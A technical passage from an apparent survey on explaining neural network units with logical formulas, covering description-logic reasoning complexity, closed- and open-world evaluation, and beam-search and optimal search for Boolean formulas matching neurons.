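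A formula with several clauses gets one such expression for each. Formula F then implies formula G exactly when the translation of G subsumes the translation of F. A fast subsumption algorithm would therefore quickly decide whether a Boolean formula implies a contradiction. That problem is co-NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest of the problems in which every "no" has a short proof. Brachman and Levesque concluded that subsumption in FL is co-NP-complete too, but their translation shows only that it is at least that hard. Donini and colleagues later classified it as PSPACE-complete.

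Brachman and Levesque called the sudden jump in complexity a "computational cliff", and it is hard to predict by intuition where it occurs. Subsumption remained polynomial when they added both "at least $n$" and chains of roles to FL⁻, which together can express "a person with at least two grandchildren".

### Worst-case complexity

Adding an ontology can also change how hard reasoning is. Brandt (2004) proved in *Polynomial Time Reasoning in a Description Logic with Existential Restrictions, GCI Axioms* that subsumption in EL remains polynomial even with an ontology of general statements. Baader, Brandt and Lutz (2005) extended this result to a larger language in *Pushing the EL Envelope*. They also proved that, with such an ontology, subsumption is ExpTime-complete in a language with only AND and "all".

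Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka established the complexity of ALC without an ontology. Baader and colleagues credit the result for ALC with an ontology to Schild (1991). Kazakov established the result for SROIQ in *SRIQ and SROIQ are Harder than SHOIQ*.

| Language | Ontology | Subsumption in the worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL | none | polynomial | Baader and colleagues |
| EL | general statements | polynomial | Brandt; Baader and colleagues |
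| AND and "all" only | general statements | ExpTime-complete | Baader and colleagues |
| ALC | none | PSPACE-complete | Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka |
| ALC | general statements | ExpTime-complete | Schild (1991) |
| SROIQ | general statements, including role chains | N2ExpTime-complete (see below) | Kazakov |

N2ExpTime is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in $2^{2^{p(n)}}$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the input and $p$ is some polynomial. Even $2^{2^{10}}$ has 309 digits. Strictly, the SROIQ entry is for satisfiability, the question of whether an expression can be true of anything. C implies D exactly when nothing can satisfy "C AND NOT D", so subsumption is the same question with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

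### Why AND and "some" stay polynomial

Suppose an ontology contains three statements:

- Every cyclist rides some bicycle.
- Every bicycle is a vehicle.
- Everything that rides some vehicle is a road user.

The algorithm of Baader and colleagues checks whether every cyclist is a road user by keeping two kinds of records. For each name, it lists the other names that must apply to anything with that name. For each role, it lists pairs of names (C, D) such that every C is linked by that role to some D.

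Each name starts with only itself and $\top$ on its list. The first statement adds the pair (cyclist, bicycle) to the list for "rides", and the second adds "vehicle" to the list for "bicycle". Every cyclist therefore rides some vehicle, so the third statement adds "road user" to the list for "cyclist". The algorithm stops when no statement adds anything more. The lists then contain every subsumption between names in the ontology.

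The algorithm never guesses or deletes a record, so the number of possible records limits its running time. With 1,000 names and 10 roles, there are about one million possible records in the name lists and ten million in the role lists.

The algorithm needs so few records because one representative individual is enough for each name. For the statement "every person has a parent who is a person", it records only the pair (person, person) for "has parent", so it doesn't have to build an endless chain of ancestors. If a subsumption does not follow, Baader and colleagues can use the finished lists to build a scene in which it fails, with the names themselves as the individuals.

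### What OR, NOT and "all" add

OR requires a program to reason by cases. Suppose an ontology states that every rider is a cyclist or a motorcyclist, and that both cyclists and motorcyclists wear helmets. To conclude that every rider wears a helmet, the program has to check both possibilities. It can't simply add "cyclist" or "motorcyclist" to the list for "rider", because the ontology doesn't guarantee either one. Twenty independent choices of this kind have more than a million combinations. Baader and colleagues proved that adding OR to EL makes subsumption with an ontology ExpTime-complete.

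Other constructors can introduce the same choice indirectly. NOT does, because everything is either A or NOT A. "At least two" does too: if an image contains a cyclist and a driver, either one person is both or the image contains at least two people. Numerical comparisons can also introduce it. EL stays polynomial when extended with "equal to" and "greater than" a fixed number, but adding "at most" makes it ExpTime-hard, because every number is either at most 0 or greater than 0.

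"All" causes a different difficulty. If everything Anna rides is red and everything Ben rides is electric, then "some bicycle" means a red bicycle for Anna and an electric one for Ben. One representative bicycle is no longer enough, so a program may need a separate one for each of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ names.

Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka separate the effects of OR and the full form of "some" on the difficulty of reasoning. They start with a language that has AND, "all", the weak form of "some", and NOT only in front of names. Checking whether an expression in this language can be true of anything takes linear time. Adding OR makes the problem NP-complete, because a program has to find one workable option for each OR. Adding the full form of "some" instead makes it co-NP-complete, a result they attribute to Donini and coworkers. In ALC, which has both, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

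The algorithm for ALC tries to build a scene that satisfies the expression. At each OR, only one option has to work, but every individual that "some" requires has to work. These two requirements alternate as the algorithm moves deeper into the expression. Quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every value of $x$ there is a value of $y$ that makes this formula true", have the same alternation, and Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka used them to prove that ALC is PSPACE-hard.

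Scenes can also grow very large. An ALC expression can require two different $r$-links at the first level and use "all" to require two more from each individual at the next. With 20 levels, the last one has over a million individuals, but the expression is only about 20 times as long as it is for one level. The program still needs little memory because it can explore one branch, discard it and start on the next.

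An ontology removes the limit on depth, because its statements apply to every new individual. Kazakov describes a standard construction in which $n$ names serve as the digits of a binary number. A few statements make each individual's number one higher than the previous individual's, which forces a chain of $2^n$ individuals.

SROIQ can force even longer chains through statements about roles. Let $v_0$ be a single step. We can state that two $v_0$ steps make a $v_1$ step, two $v_1$ steps make a $v_2$ step, and so on. After $n$ such statements, $v_n$ covers $2^n$ steps at once. Kazakov uses these long steps to compare matching digits of numbers that are $2^n$ digits long, so counting through all of them takes $2^{2^n}$ stages. *Worst-Case Optimal Reasoning for the Horn-DL Fragments of OWL 1 and 2* shows that reasoning is still 2ExpTime-complete, and so takes doubly exponential time in the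 worst case, even in Horn-SROIQ, a fragment that excludes statements that force a choice between alternatives.

### When evaluation avoids the cost

Almost none of this matters if we only evaluate explanations on fully annotated data. A program can evaluate an expression from the inside out, as we did for the riding scene. OR needs no case split, because the program already knows which individuals satisfy each side. For "all", the program only has to check the links in the scene, because no others can exist.

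For 10,000 images with ten objects each and 300,000 links in total, evaluating an expression with six parts takes at most about 2.5 million elementary steps, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. ALC expressions therefore take little more time to evaluate than EL expressions of the same size. Searching for a good expression and proving something about the network itself are separate problems.

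Reasoning becomes hard again if we ask whether explanations are equivalent beyond the dataset. If every bicycle in the dataset is outdoors, "bicycle" and "bicycle AND outdoors" cover the same images and have the same IoU, but they make different predictions about a bicycle in a hallway. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka show that subsumption is co-NP-hard even for Boolean formulas without any roles. Short formulas are still practical to compare, because two formulas that use ten labels between them require checking at most 1,024 combinations of label values.

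The difficulty can also return when an ontology has to fill gaps in the annotations. A simple hierarchy is easy to handle because a program can add the missing labels once, as Massidda and Bacciu did, and then evaluate expressions as before. This doesn't work for a statement like "every rider is a cyclist or a motorcyclist". If an annotator has only written "rider", the rider could be either, and instance checking has to consider both possibilities.

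### Missing annotations and the meaning of NOT

The closed-world assumption treats everything absent from the data as false. Databases usually make this assumption, as do the methods that score Boolean formulas by IoU. Description logic reasoners normally make the open-world assumption, under which a missing label is treated as unknown.

The choice between a closed-world and an open-world reading can greatly change an explanation's score. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 200 images that show a person without a helmet. Another 1,000 images show a person with a helmet, but annotators recorded the helmet in only 900 of them. Under the closed-world reading, "person AND NOT helmet" covers the 200 correct images and 100 wrong ones, so its IoU is 200/300, or 0.67, even though it describes the feature perfectly. Under the open-world reading, "NOT helmet" follows only for images where annotators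 recorded that the helmet is absent. If they recorded no absences, the same explanation covers nothing and its IoU is zero.

Adding a fact can invalidate a conclusion drawn by a closed-world program. If an annotator adds an overlooked helmet, for example, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that there was none. This never happens with an open-world program, because it only draws conclusions that hold whether the missing facts are true or false.

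An ontology can supply some negative information. If it states that nothing is both a bicycle and a car, then "NOT bicycle" follows for any object with the label "car". Baader and colleagues show that reasoning in EL still takes polynomial time with such statements. Such statements are not enough to establish that an image contains no bicycle at all. As with "all", that requires a statement that the list of objects is complete. Closed-world evaluation assumes this completeness for every image and every label, so the reliability of an explanation with NOT depends on how thoroughly the annotators labeled the images.

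### The case against restricting languages

Brachman and Levesque recommended that designers of general-purpose knowledge bases leave out constructors that make reasoning intractable. In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Doyle and Patil (1991) argued that this "destroys the generality" of such systems. They had worked with NIKL, a description system without OR or NOT. It could not define a legally employable person in the United States (someone of employable age who is either a citizen or a legal immigrant) or essential hypertension (hypertension without any of the known causes).

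Users had to enter such concepts as bare names without definitions, and the program could not place them in the hierarchy. When a team rebuilt ABEL, a medical diagnosis program, in NIKL, the system could classify fewer than a third of its concepts. ABEL and another medical program had originally used compatible descriptions of causes, but their developers invented different workarounds in NIKL, and the descriptions were no longer compatible.

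Doyle and Patil also rejected worst-case time as the measure of a language. NIKL's classifier could take exponential time, but it was fast in practice because most concepts had no definitions for it to compare. They proposed limiting difficult constructors instead of banning them, for instance by allowing only a few short ORs. In their view, users could interrupt a program that took too long, and should weigh the value of an answer against the time it takes.

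According to Doyle and Patil, Levesque and Brachman had already considered relying on average speed but rejected it because the most critical applications, where lives may be at stake, need a guarantee. They also opposed incomplete reasoning, in which a program may miss valid conclusions, because the program might then infer less from a definition than its user does. Donini and colleagues describe this problem in early subsumption algorithms, whose "yes" answers were always correct but whose "no" answers could be wrong. A wrong "no" would make two equivalent explanations look different to someone comparing them.

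Restricting the language protected less against intractability than Brachman and Levesque had hoped. Nebel (1988) argued that their result and his own together meant that reasoning is intractable in any non-trivial description language. He later showed that reasoning with even just AND and "all" is intractable once users can name expressions. According to Baader and colleagues, researchers largely stopped looking for tractable description logics from the mid-1990s. They instead built optimised programs for expressive ones, which often ran well despite exponential worst cases. This approach was close to what Doyle and Patil had wanted, except that the programs still gave complete answers.

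Experience with SROIQ also supports their point about worst cases. Krötzsch (2011) noted on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list that the second exponential in SROIQ's worst-case complexity comes from role chains. Complex chains were rare in ontologies at the time, so the effect tended to be small.

EL, however, proved useful despite its restrictions. Baader and colleagues report that the medical terminology SNOMED uses EL, and that EL with transitive roles can express large parts of GALEN, another medical knowledge base. Klinov and Parsia (2013) report in *Consequence-based Reasoning for Lightweight Description Logics* that Kazakov classified the full GALEN in a few seconds in 2009. This is strong evidence that reasoning is fast for ontologies close to EL, but we can't infer from it how long a reasoner would take on an ontology with many ORs.

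EL also handles some of Doyle and Patil's examples better than NIKL did. An EL ontology can state that every citizen of employable age is legally employable, and that every legal immigrant of employable age is. A program can then infer that these people are legally employable, but not that nobody else is. We could similarly explain a feature with the new name "two-wheeler" and state that bicycles and motorcycles are two-wheelers.

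Essential hypertension is harder to define because EL cannot express that a disease has none of the known causes. ALC can, but under the open-world assumption a program still needs records ruling out each cause before it can apply the definition to a patient.

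## Searching for Boolean formulas that match a neuron

Most explanations of neurons in image networks use only labels, AND, OR and NOT, and researchers score them on annotated images under the closed-world assumption. Computing the IoU of one formula is then quick, but there are far too many formulas to score them all.

### One label per neuron

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) considers only single labels, so it can try every one. Its dataset, Broden, merges five annotated image collections and has labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The method computes the IoU of a channel with each of 1,197 labels and returns the label with the highest score. The channel counts as a detector for that label if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If a channel fires at 100 locations and a label is true at 100, they need to share only eight. Changing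 the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks compared.

Bau and colleagues then asked people to judge the labels for AlexNet. Each rater saw 15 images with the regions that most activated a channel, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These figures cover only channels where raters had already agreed with a human description. The gap is wider in the first layer because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns those channels detect. More generally, a channel that responds to something Broden does not label gets a low score, however clear the pattern is to a person.

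In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels are easier to label than other directions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced each channel with a weighted sum of all of them. The rotated layer carries the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation gives the same outputs. However, the number of different labels with a detector fell by 80%. Single channels in this layer are therefore much easier to label than random directions, although well-chosen directions could be easier still.

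A single label doesn't fully describe some channels. One channel in GoogLeNet, another image network, responded to both horses and dogs, but a method restricted to single labels can assign it only one of those two.

### Beam search

Mu and Andreas extended the method to formulas. They used beam search, which builds formulas one label at a time and keeps only a few of the best at each length:

1. Compute the IoU of every label on its own and keep the ten best.
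2. Combine each of the ten with every label, using AND, OR and AND NOT.
3. Compute the IoU of the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the maximum length, then return the best formula found.

For example, the search can reach "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" by starting with "water", adding "OR river" and then adding "AND NOT blue". With 1,105 labels, each round scores about 33,000 formulas, so a search up to length ten scores about 300,000. The search never returns to a formula it has dropped, even if adding one more label would have produced the best formula.

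Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels, an increase of 68%. Beyond ten labels, the gains were small. Some increase was inevitable, because the search can keep a shorter formula if no longer one improves on it.

Longer formulas also distinguished between units that had shared a label. With single labels, 15 units were labelled "pool table" and 12 "house", and 42% of the explanations were unique. At length three, 97% were unique, and at length ten all were. Mu and Andreas interpret this as evidence that the units are specialised. That may be so, but with so many formulas available, two units with slightly different activations would probably get different formulas even if they detected much the same thing.

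They inspected 128 units by hand and judged 88 (69%) meaningful. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the meaningful units, 28 were like the detector of vertical rails, and 50 had labels that were related in meaning, such as several words for towers or for parts of bathrooms. The remaining ten used AND NOT to pick out a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue. Another person might have sorted the units differently.

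In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, using formulas of length three instead of single labels raised average precision from 0.15 to 0.18 and average recall from 0.14 to 0.15 on the same type of network.

### Neurons that compare sentences

Mu and Andreas also studied a natural language inference network, which takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They trained it on 570,000 sentence pairs and probed 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer with 10,000 other pairs. They analysed only neurons that were active on at least 500 of the probing pairs.

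The vocabulary had labels for whether each of 2,000 common words, and each part of speech, appeared in the premise or in the hypothesis. Four further labels indicated whether the two sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words.

Many formulas exposed crude shortcuts. One neuron favoured "contradiction" and fired mainly when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis. Another favoured "entailment" and fired when the premise and hypothesis shared most of their words. A third fired when the hypothesis contained "nobody" (IoU 0.465).

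A high IoU did not always make a neuron easy to understand. Mu and Andreas marked one neuron as unclear even though its formula had an IoU of 0.586. The formula is true when the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis contains none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Most sentence pairs meet this condition, so the formula can overlap heavily with any neuron that fires often.

When units with a high IoU were active, predictions tended to be more accurate in the image network (a correlation of 0.31) but less accurate in the sentence network (−0.60). Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the vocabulary. Recognising objects helps a network recognise a scene, but checking for particular words is not enough to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A neuron that closely matches a short formula over words is therefore likely to reflect a shortcut.

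### Using formulas to change predictions

If a formula describes what a neuron responds to, it should help predict how changing the input affects the network. Mu and Andreas tested this with "copy-paste" examples. They chose neurons strongly connected to a particular output and edited inputs by hand to make each neuron's formula true or false.

One unit that fires for water that is not blue contributes to the prediction "swimming hole". Making the water in a picture blue changed the prediction to "grotto", including in several networks that had not been probed. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though not in all the other networks. Very small igloos had no effect.

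The sentence network correctly predicted that the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" entails the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". They then changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts, and the network predicted contradiction, as expected from the "nobody" neuron.

These edits show that the formulas can reveal real weaknesses, but they don't establish that the chosen neuron caused the change, because recolouring water or adding a word affects many neurons. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the explanations as causal proof, and caution that a network may encode a concept even if no neuron's formula includes it.

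### The number of possible formulas

Beam search scores only a tiny fraction of the formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin count the rest under two assumptions: no label appears twice in a formula, and each step adds one label to the formula built so far. With $m$ labels, $c$ connectives and a maximum length of $n$, the number of formulas is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c^{\,k-1}\, m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1).$$

For the 1,198 labels in their version of Broden, three connectives and a maximum length of three, this gives:

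- 1,198 formulas with one label
- 3 × 1,198 × 1,197 = 4,302,018 with two
- 9 × 1,198 × 1,197 × 1,196 = 15,435,640,584 with three

The total is about 1.54 × 10¹⁰, but this counts "water OR river" and "river OR water" separately, so there are fewer formulas with different meanings. If scoring one formula took 0.005 seconds, scoring them all for a single neuron would take about 21,400 hours, or nearly two and a half years. Each additional label multiplies the number of formulas by about 3,600, so there are about 10³⁵ formulas of length ten.

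### Estimating scores to save time

A search can save time by estimating a formula's IoU before computing it. If the estimate is never too low, the search can safely skip any formula whose estimate is below the scores it already has. An estimate with this property is called admissible.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* introduced such an estimate for beam search. The estimate uses the sizes of the labelled regions, their overlaps with the neuron's activation, and rectangles drawn around and inside each region. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 pixels of an image, of which 30 are labelled "water" and 25 "river". "Water OR river" could cover all 50. "Water AND river" can cover at most 25, and so can "water AND NOT river", because only 25 of the 50 pixels are not river.

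The rectangles set a minimum size for the region the formula describes. If "water" covers 100 pixels, "river" covers 80, and the rectangles around them overlap by at most 40, then "water OR river" covers at least 140. Its IoU in this image is at most 50/(50 + 140 − 50), or 0.36. For a whole dataset, the method adds up the intersections and unions over all images before dividing.

In a test on 100 units, ordinary beam search computed the exact IoU of 39,656 formulas per unit on average, while the guided search computed it for only 129, though some units needed far more. The time per unit fell from more than 60 minutes to less than two. The guided search returns the best formula that ordinary beam search could have found, but it can't find a better one.

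This speed made it practical to divide each unit's activations into five ranges and find a formula for each. The lowest range had an average IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest, but its formulas were mostly lists of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced similar formulas in every range. The search evidently returns such formulas when activations have no particular meaning, and their IoU is higher because they cover large parts of most images.

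### Finding the best formula of all

La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. It keeps an upper and a lower limit on the IoU that each partial formula can reach, and discards partial formulas that cannot lead to the highest IoU.

To calculate these limits, they distinguish between unique elements, which are locations with exactly one label, and common elements, which have two or more. They call locations where the formula is true but the feature does not fire "extras". If $I$ counts the locations where both hold, $E$ counts the extras, and the superscripts $U$ and $C$ stand for unique and common, then

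$$\text{IoU} = \frac{I^U + I^C}{|N| + E^U + E^C},$$

where $|N|$ is the number of locations where the feature fires.

The effect of a connective on unique elements is easy to calculate. AND removes them all, because a location with one label cannot satisfy two. OR keeps those of both sides, and AND NOT keeps those of the left side. For common elements, the counts alone give only a range. Suppose the feature fires at $c$ common elements, of which the formula so far covers $a$ and the new label covers $b$:

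| Connective | Fewest common elements covered | Most common elements covered |
|---|---|---|
| OR | the larger of $a$ and $b$ | the smaller of $a + b$ and $c$ |
| AND | the larger of $a + b - c$ and 0 | the smaller of $a$ and $b$ |
| AND NOT | the larger of $a - b$ and 0 | the smaller of $a$ and $c - b$ |

For example, if $c = 20$, $a = 10$ and $b = 12$, AND covers between 2 and 10 of them. The same rules bound the common extras if $c$ is replaced by the number of common elements where the feature does not fire.

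### A small example

The following invented dataset has 26 locations and four labels. The feature fires at eight locations.

| Labels at the location | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| table, dining room | 4 | 0 |
| chair, dining room | 3 | 0 |
| lamp | 1 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 4 |
| chair | 0 | 4 |
| dining room | 0 | 10 |

In one example, a beam search keeps two formulas at each length. The best single labels are "dining room", with an IoU of 7/18, and "table", with 4/12. At length two, the best formulas are "table AND dining room" (4/8) and "dining room OR lamp" (8/18, or 0.444). "Table OR chair" comes third with 7/16, or 0.438, so the search drops it. The search ends with "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", which has an IoU of 5/8, or 0.625.

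The best formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 7/8, or 0.875. Beam search missed it because "table OR chair" has a low IoU until "AND dining room" excludes eight inputs that don't activate the neuron.

The search can identify this formula from the limits, without comparing individual locations. "Table" and "chair" never occur together, so "table OR chair" covers exactly 4 + 3 = 7 of the common elements where the feature fires. "Dining room" also covers 7, which is all of them. By the rule for AND, the combined formula covers at least 7 + 7 − 7 = 7 and at most 7. AND removes all unique extras, and this dataset has no common extras, so the IoU must be 7/8.

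The algorithm can now discard whole groups of formulas. Any formula that starts with "dining room" and adds labels only with OR keeps the ten unique extras of "dining room", so its IoU is at most 8/18 even if it covers all eight locations where the feature fires. This calculation rules out nine formulas.

On real data, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Count the unique and common elements for each label, and calculate limits on the IoU of formulas that start with it.
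2. Take the candidate with the highest upper limit. This strategy is known as best-first search.
3. If its limits come from totals over the whole dataset, recalculate them image by image and put it back in the queue. This takes longer but gives tighter limits, because two labels can't overlap if they occur in different images.
4. If the candidate can still grow, add every label with every connective and calculate limits for the results. Otherwise, compute its exact IoU and use the counts to tighten the limits of similar formulas.
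5. Discard every candidate whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far, and return to step 2 until none are left.

The upper limits are never too low, so the algorithm cannot discard a formula that is better than the one it returns.

### Running times

La Rosa and Gilpin tested the algorithm on 50 units of a ResNet with three datasets. Labels never overlap in Cityscapes, which has 25, or in an extended version of ADE20K, which has 847, but they often overlap in Broden, which has 1,198. They allowed up to three labels per formula and kept five formulas at each step of beam search. They also built a beam search guided by their own limits. The table gives the average number of seconds per unit.

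| Dataset | Optimal algorithm | Beam search with their limits | Earlier guided beam search | Ordinary beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.08 | 0.17 | 10.37 | 2.77 |
| ADE20K | 91 | 12 | 38 | 450 |
| Broden | 5,768 | 123 | 102 | 5,929 |

On Broden, the optimal algorithm took about 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than ordinary beam search. It calculated about 128 million estimates per unit but only 47 exact IoUs. At this rate, all 512 units of the ResNet-18 layer would take about 34 days on one graphics card, compared with less than a day for either guided beam search.

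The two guided searches differ more in speed when formulas are long. On ADE20K, raising the maximum length from three labels to 20 increased the earlier method's time from 0.6 minutes per unit to more than 25, while the new method still took less than half a minute.

### How much beam search misses

La Rosa and Gilpin used the optimal explanation for each unit to check how often beam search had found it. On Broden, beam search and the optimal method gave different explanations for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161.

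Some of these differences were ties, in which both formulas used the same labels and had the same IoU. Ties made up 17% of the differences in ResNet-18, 2% in AlexNet and 27% in DenseNet-161. Beam search therefore returned a formula with a lower IoU for about 7% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet-161.

Among units with different explanations, the average IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet, and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Judged by IoU alone, beam search is a good approximation for formulas of this length.

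Formulas with similar scores can give a reader quite different ideas of what a unit detects. For one ResNet-18 unit, beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.044, while the optimal formula was "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", with an IoU of 0.047. Neither formula describes the unit well, and the small difference in IoU is weak evidence that the optimal one is closer to what the unit detects.

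In other cases, the optimal formula is easier to interpret. For another ResNet-18 unit, similar to the small example above, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp" and the optimal algorithm returned "(table OR chair) AND dining room". The IoU rose only from 0.045 to 0.051, but the new formula describes a single kind of scene instead of adding an unrelated object.

Ties between formulas can also affect how a reader interprets a unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms to support that. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, and the dataset does have pictures of flowers in dining rooms.

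La Rosa and Gilpin regard the second formula as the correct one. It is less misleading about what the data contain, but it also implies that the unit would fire for a ball pit in a dining room, which has not been tested. The two formulas have the same IoU, so a guarantee of the highest IoU gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them would require testing the unit on a new image.

### Limits of the guarantee

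The guarantee applies to a particular dataset, vocabulary and activation range, and to formulas up to the chosen length. It also depends on La Rosa and Gilpin's assumptions that formulas are built one label at a time and never repeat a label. The search therefore cannot form "(person AND bicycle) OR (dog AND leash)", which joins two two-label formulas, or express "exactly one of A and B", which requires repeating labels.

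The connectives must also be false wherever both of their parts are false. AND, OR and AND NOT meet this condition, but "A OR NOT B" does not, because it is true at locations with neither label. With such a connective, the division into unique and common elements would not give the correct IoU. Researchers can add other connectives that meet the condition if they supply limits for them.

The algorithm slows down when many formulas have similar limits. This happens for units with an IoU below 0.04 and for units that don't respond to anything specific, because no formula matches them much better than the others. It also happens when a dataset has few unique elements. In the sentence data, for instance, nearly every pair has many labels, so the algorithm has to rely on the wide ranges for common elements.

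Longer formulas are even harder to search for. The algorithm calculates an upper limit on how much the remaining labels could improve a formula by assuming that the most helpful labels in the dataset fit together perfectly. This assumption becomes less realistic when there are more labels left to add, so the limits rule out fewer formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin found that the search already explores formulas in nearly the same order as an exhaustive one. They tested the optimal algorithm on formulas with at most three labels, whereas Mu and Andreas used ten.

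La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and using the optimal algorithm only for units that appear interpretable, because finding the highest IoU matters little for units that no formula describes well. This would save the most time in networks like DenseNet-161, where the explanations that changed had an average IoU close to the 0.04 cut-off even after optimisation.

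## Finding a description logic expression that fits the examples

Description logics let explanations mention relations between objects, but they also make explanations harder to find. Because "some" and "all" can be nested to follow chains of links of any length, even a small vocabulary gives infinitely many expressions. Most search methods look for an expression that fits positive and negative examples.

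The fitting problem for a language is to decide whether any of its expressions fits the examples. The size-restricted fitting problem adds a number $k$ to the input and allows only expressions of size $k$ or less. We begin without an ontology, so each example is a complete scene, such as an image and everything in it, with one marked individual.

### Fitting with a size limit

Funk and colleagues proved that size-restricted fitting is NP-complete for every fragment of ALC that contains "some" or "all", even with one positive example, one negative example, and a vocabulary of two role names and one concept name. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from having many examples or many labels.

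The problem is in NP because a computer can evaluate a proposed expression in polynomial time. To show that it is among the hardest problems in NP, Funk and colleagues translate the hitting set problem into it. That problem is to decide, given several sets of numbers and a limit $k$, whether some group of at most $k$ numbers includes a member of every set. For the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the group {1, 4} works, but no single number does.

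The translation turns each set into a path. The numbers go up to 4, so each path has four steps, and each step is an $r$-link. The individual at the end has the label A. Some steps also have a detour, which reaches the same place by two $s$-links. A path has a detour at step $i$ only if $i$ is not in its set:

- The path for {1, 3} has detours at steps 2 and 4.
- The path for {2, 4} has detours at steps 1 and 3.
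- An extra path, for the empty set, has detours at all four steps.

If an individual on a path lacks an $r$-link or an $s$-link, the translation adds the missing link from it to a dead end. The dead end does not have the label A, and its links lead only back to itself.

The negative example has $r$-links to the start of the paths for {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The positive example has $r$-links to the start of all three paths. To separate them, an expression has to describe a route to A that exists only on the extra path. The group {1, 4} gives such a route, with detours at steps 1 and 4:

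$$\exists r.\exists s.\exists s.\exists r.\exists r.\exists s.\exists s.A.$$

On the path for {1, 3}, the first $s$-link leads to the dead end because there is no detour at step 1. On the path for {2, 4}, there is a detour at step 1 but not at step 4. The expression is therefore false of the negative example. Its size is 8, counting one unit for the link to the start, four for the steps, two for the detours and one for A.

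A route with only one detour would have size 7, but it would also exist on one of the two other paths. For instance, if the detour is at step 1, the route exists on the path for {2, 4}. In general, where $n$ is the number of steps, an expression of size $n + k + 2$ fits exactly when the sets have a hitting set of $k$ numbers. A fast algorithm for size-restricted fitting would therefore also solve the hitting set problem quickly.

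Other constructors do not allow a shorter answer. Every individual on the paths has exactly one $r$-link and one $s$-link, so "some" and "all" mean the same there. If an OR fits, a side that is true of the only positive example fits by itself, and if an AND fits, so does a side that is false of the only negative example. Funk and colleagues extend this argument to subexpressions and to NOT.

For languages with "all" but not "some", the problem can be converted into its mirror image. The conversion swaps "some" with "all", AND with OR, and the positive examples with the negative ones. It also gives each label to exactly the individuals that lacked it. An expression fits the original examples exactly when its mirror image fits the new ones.

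### When a larger language makes fitting easier

Without a size limit, fitting takes polynomial time if the language has both AND and OR. For full ALC, we saw that a fit exists exactly when no positive example is bisimilar to a negative one. A computer can test this by listing all pairs of individuals with the same labels, then repeatedly deleting any pair in which one individual has a link that the other cannot match, until no more pairs can be deleted. Two links match if they have the same role and the individuals they lead to form a pair still on the list. For 1,000 individuals there are at most a million pairs, so there are at most a million deletions.

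Funk and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard in several smaller languages: "all" alone, "all" with AND, and "all" with AND and "some". By the mirror-image argument, it is also NP-hard for "some" alone, "some" with OR, and "some" with OR and "all".

Their proof translates Boolean formulas into examples. Each clause becomes a positive example, and each variable becomes one step, with an $r_1$-link for "true" and an $r_0$-link for "false". The steps lead to an individual labelled F exactly when the chosen values make the clause true. For the clause "p OR NOT q", every route leads to F except $r_0$ followed by $r_1$. The expression $\forall r_1.\forall r_0.F$ represents setting p to true and q to false. The only negative example lacks the label F and is linked only to itself.

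In the small languages with "all", an expression has to use the same values for every clause, so finding one that fits the examples means satisfying the whole formula. OR makes this easy because the expression can list different values for each clause, and it is easy to satisfy one clause at a time. AND similarly helps with negative examples, because the expression can rule them out one by one.

EL has AND but not OR, so a single pattern has to match all the positive examples. Funk, Jung and colleagues (2019) proved in *Learning Description Logic Concepts* that fitting in EL is ExpTime-complete, even without an ontology. A fit exists exactly when there is no simulation from the product of the positive examples to the negative example. The product makes this hard to compute, since ten scenes with ten individuals each can have a product with ten billion individuals.

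We can see the effect in an invented example with four rings, of 2, 3, 5 and 7 individuals. Each individual has an $r$-link to the next one in its ring, and one individual in each ring has the label A. These four labelled individuals are the positive examples. The negative example also has the label A, but its only $r$-link leads to an unlabelled individual that is linked to itself.

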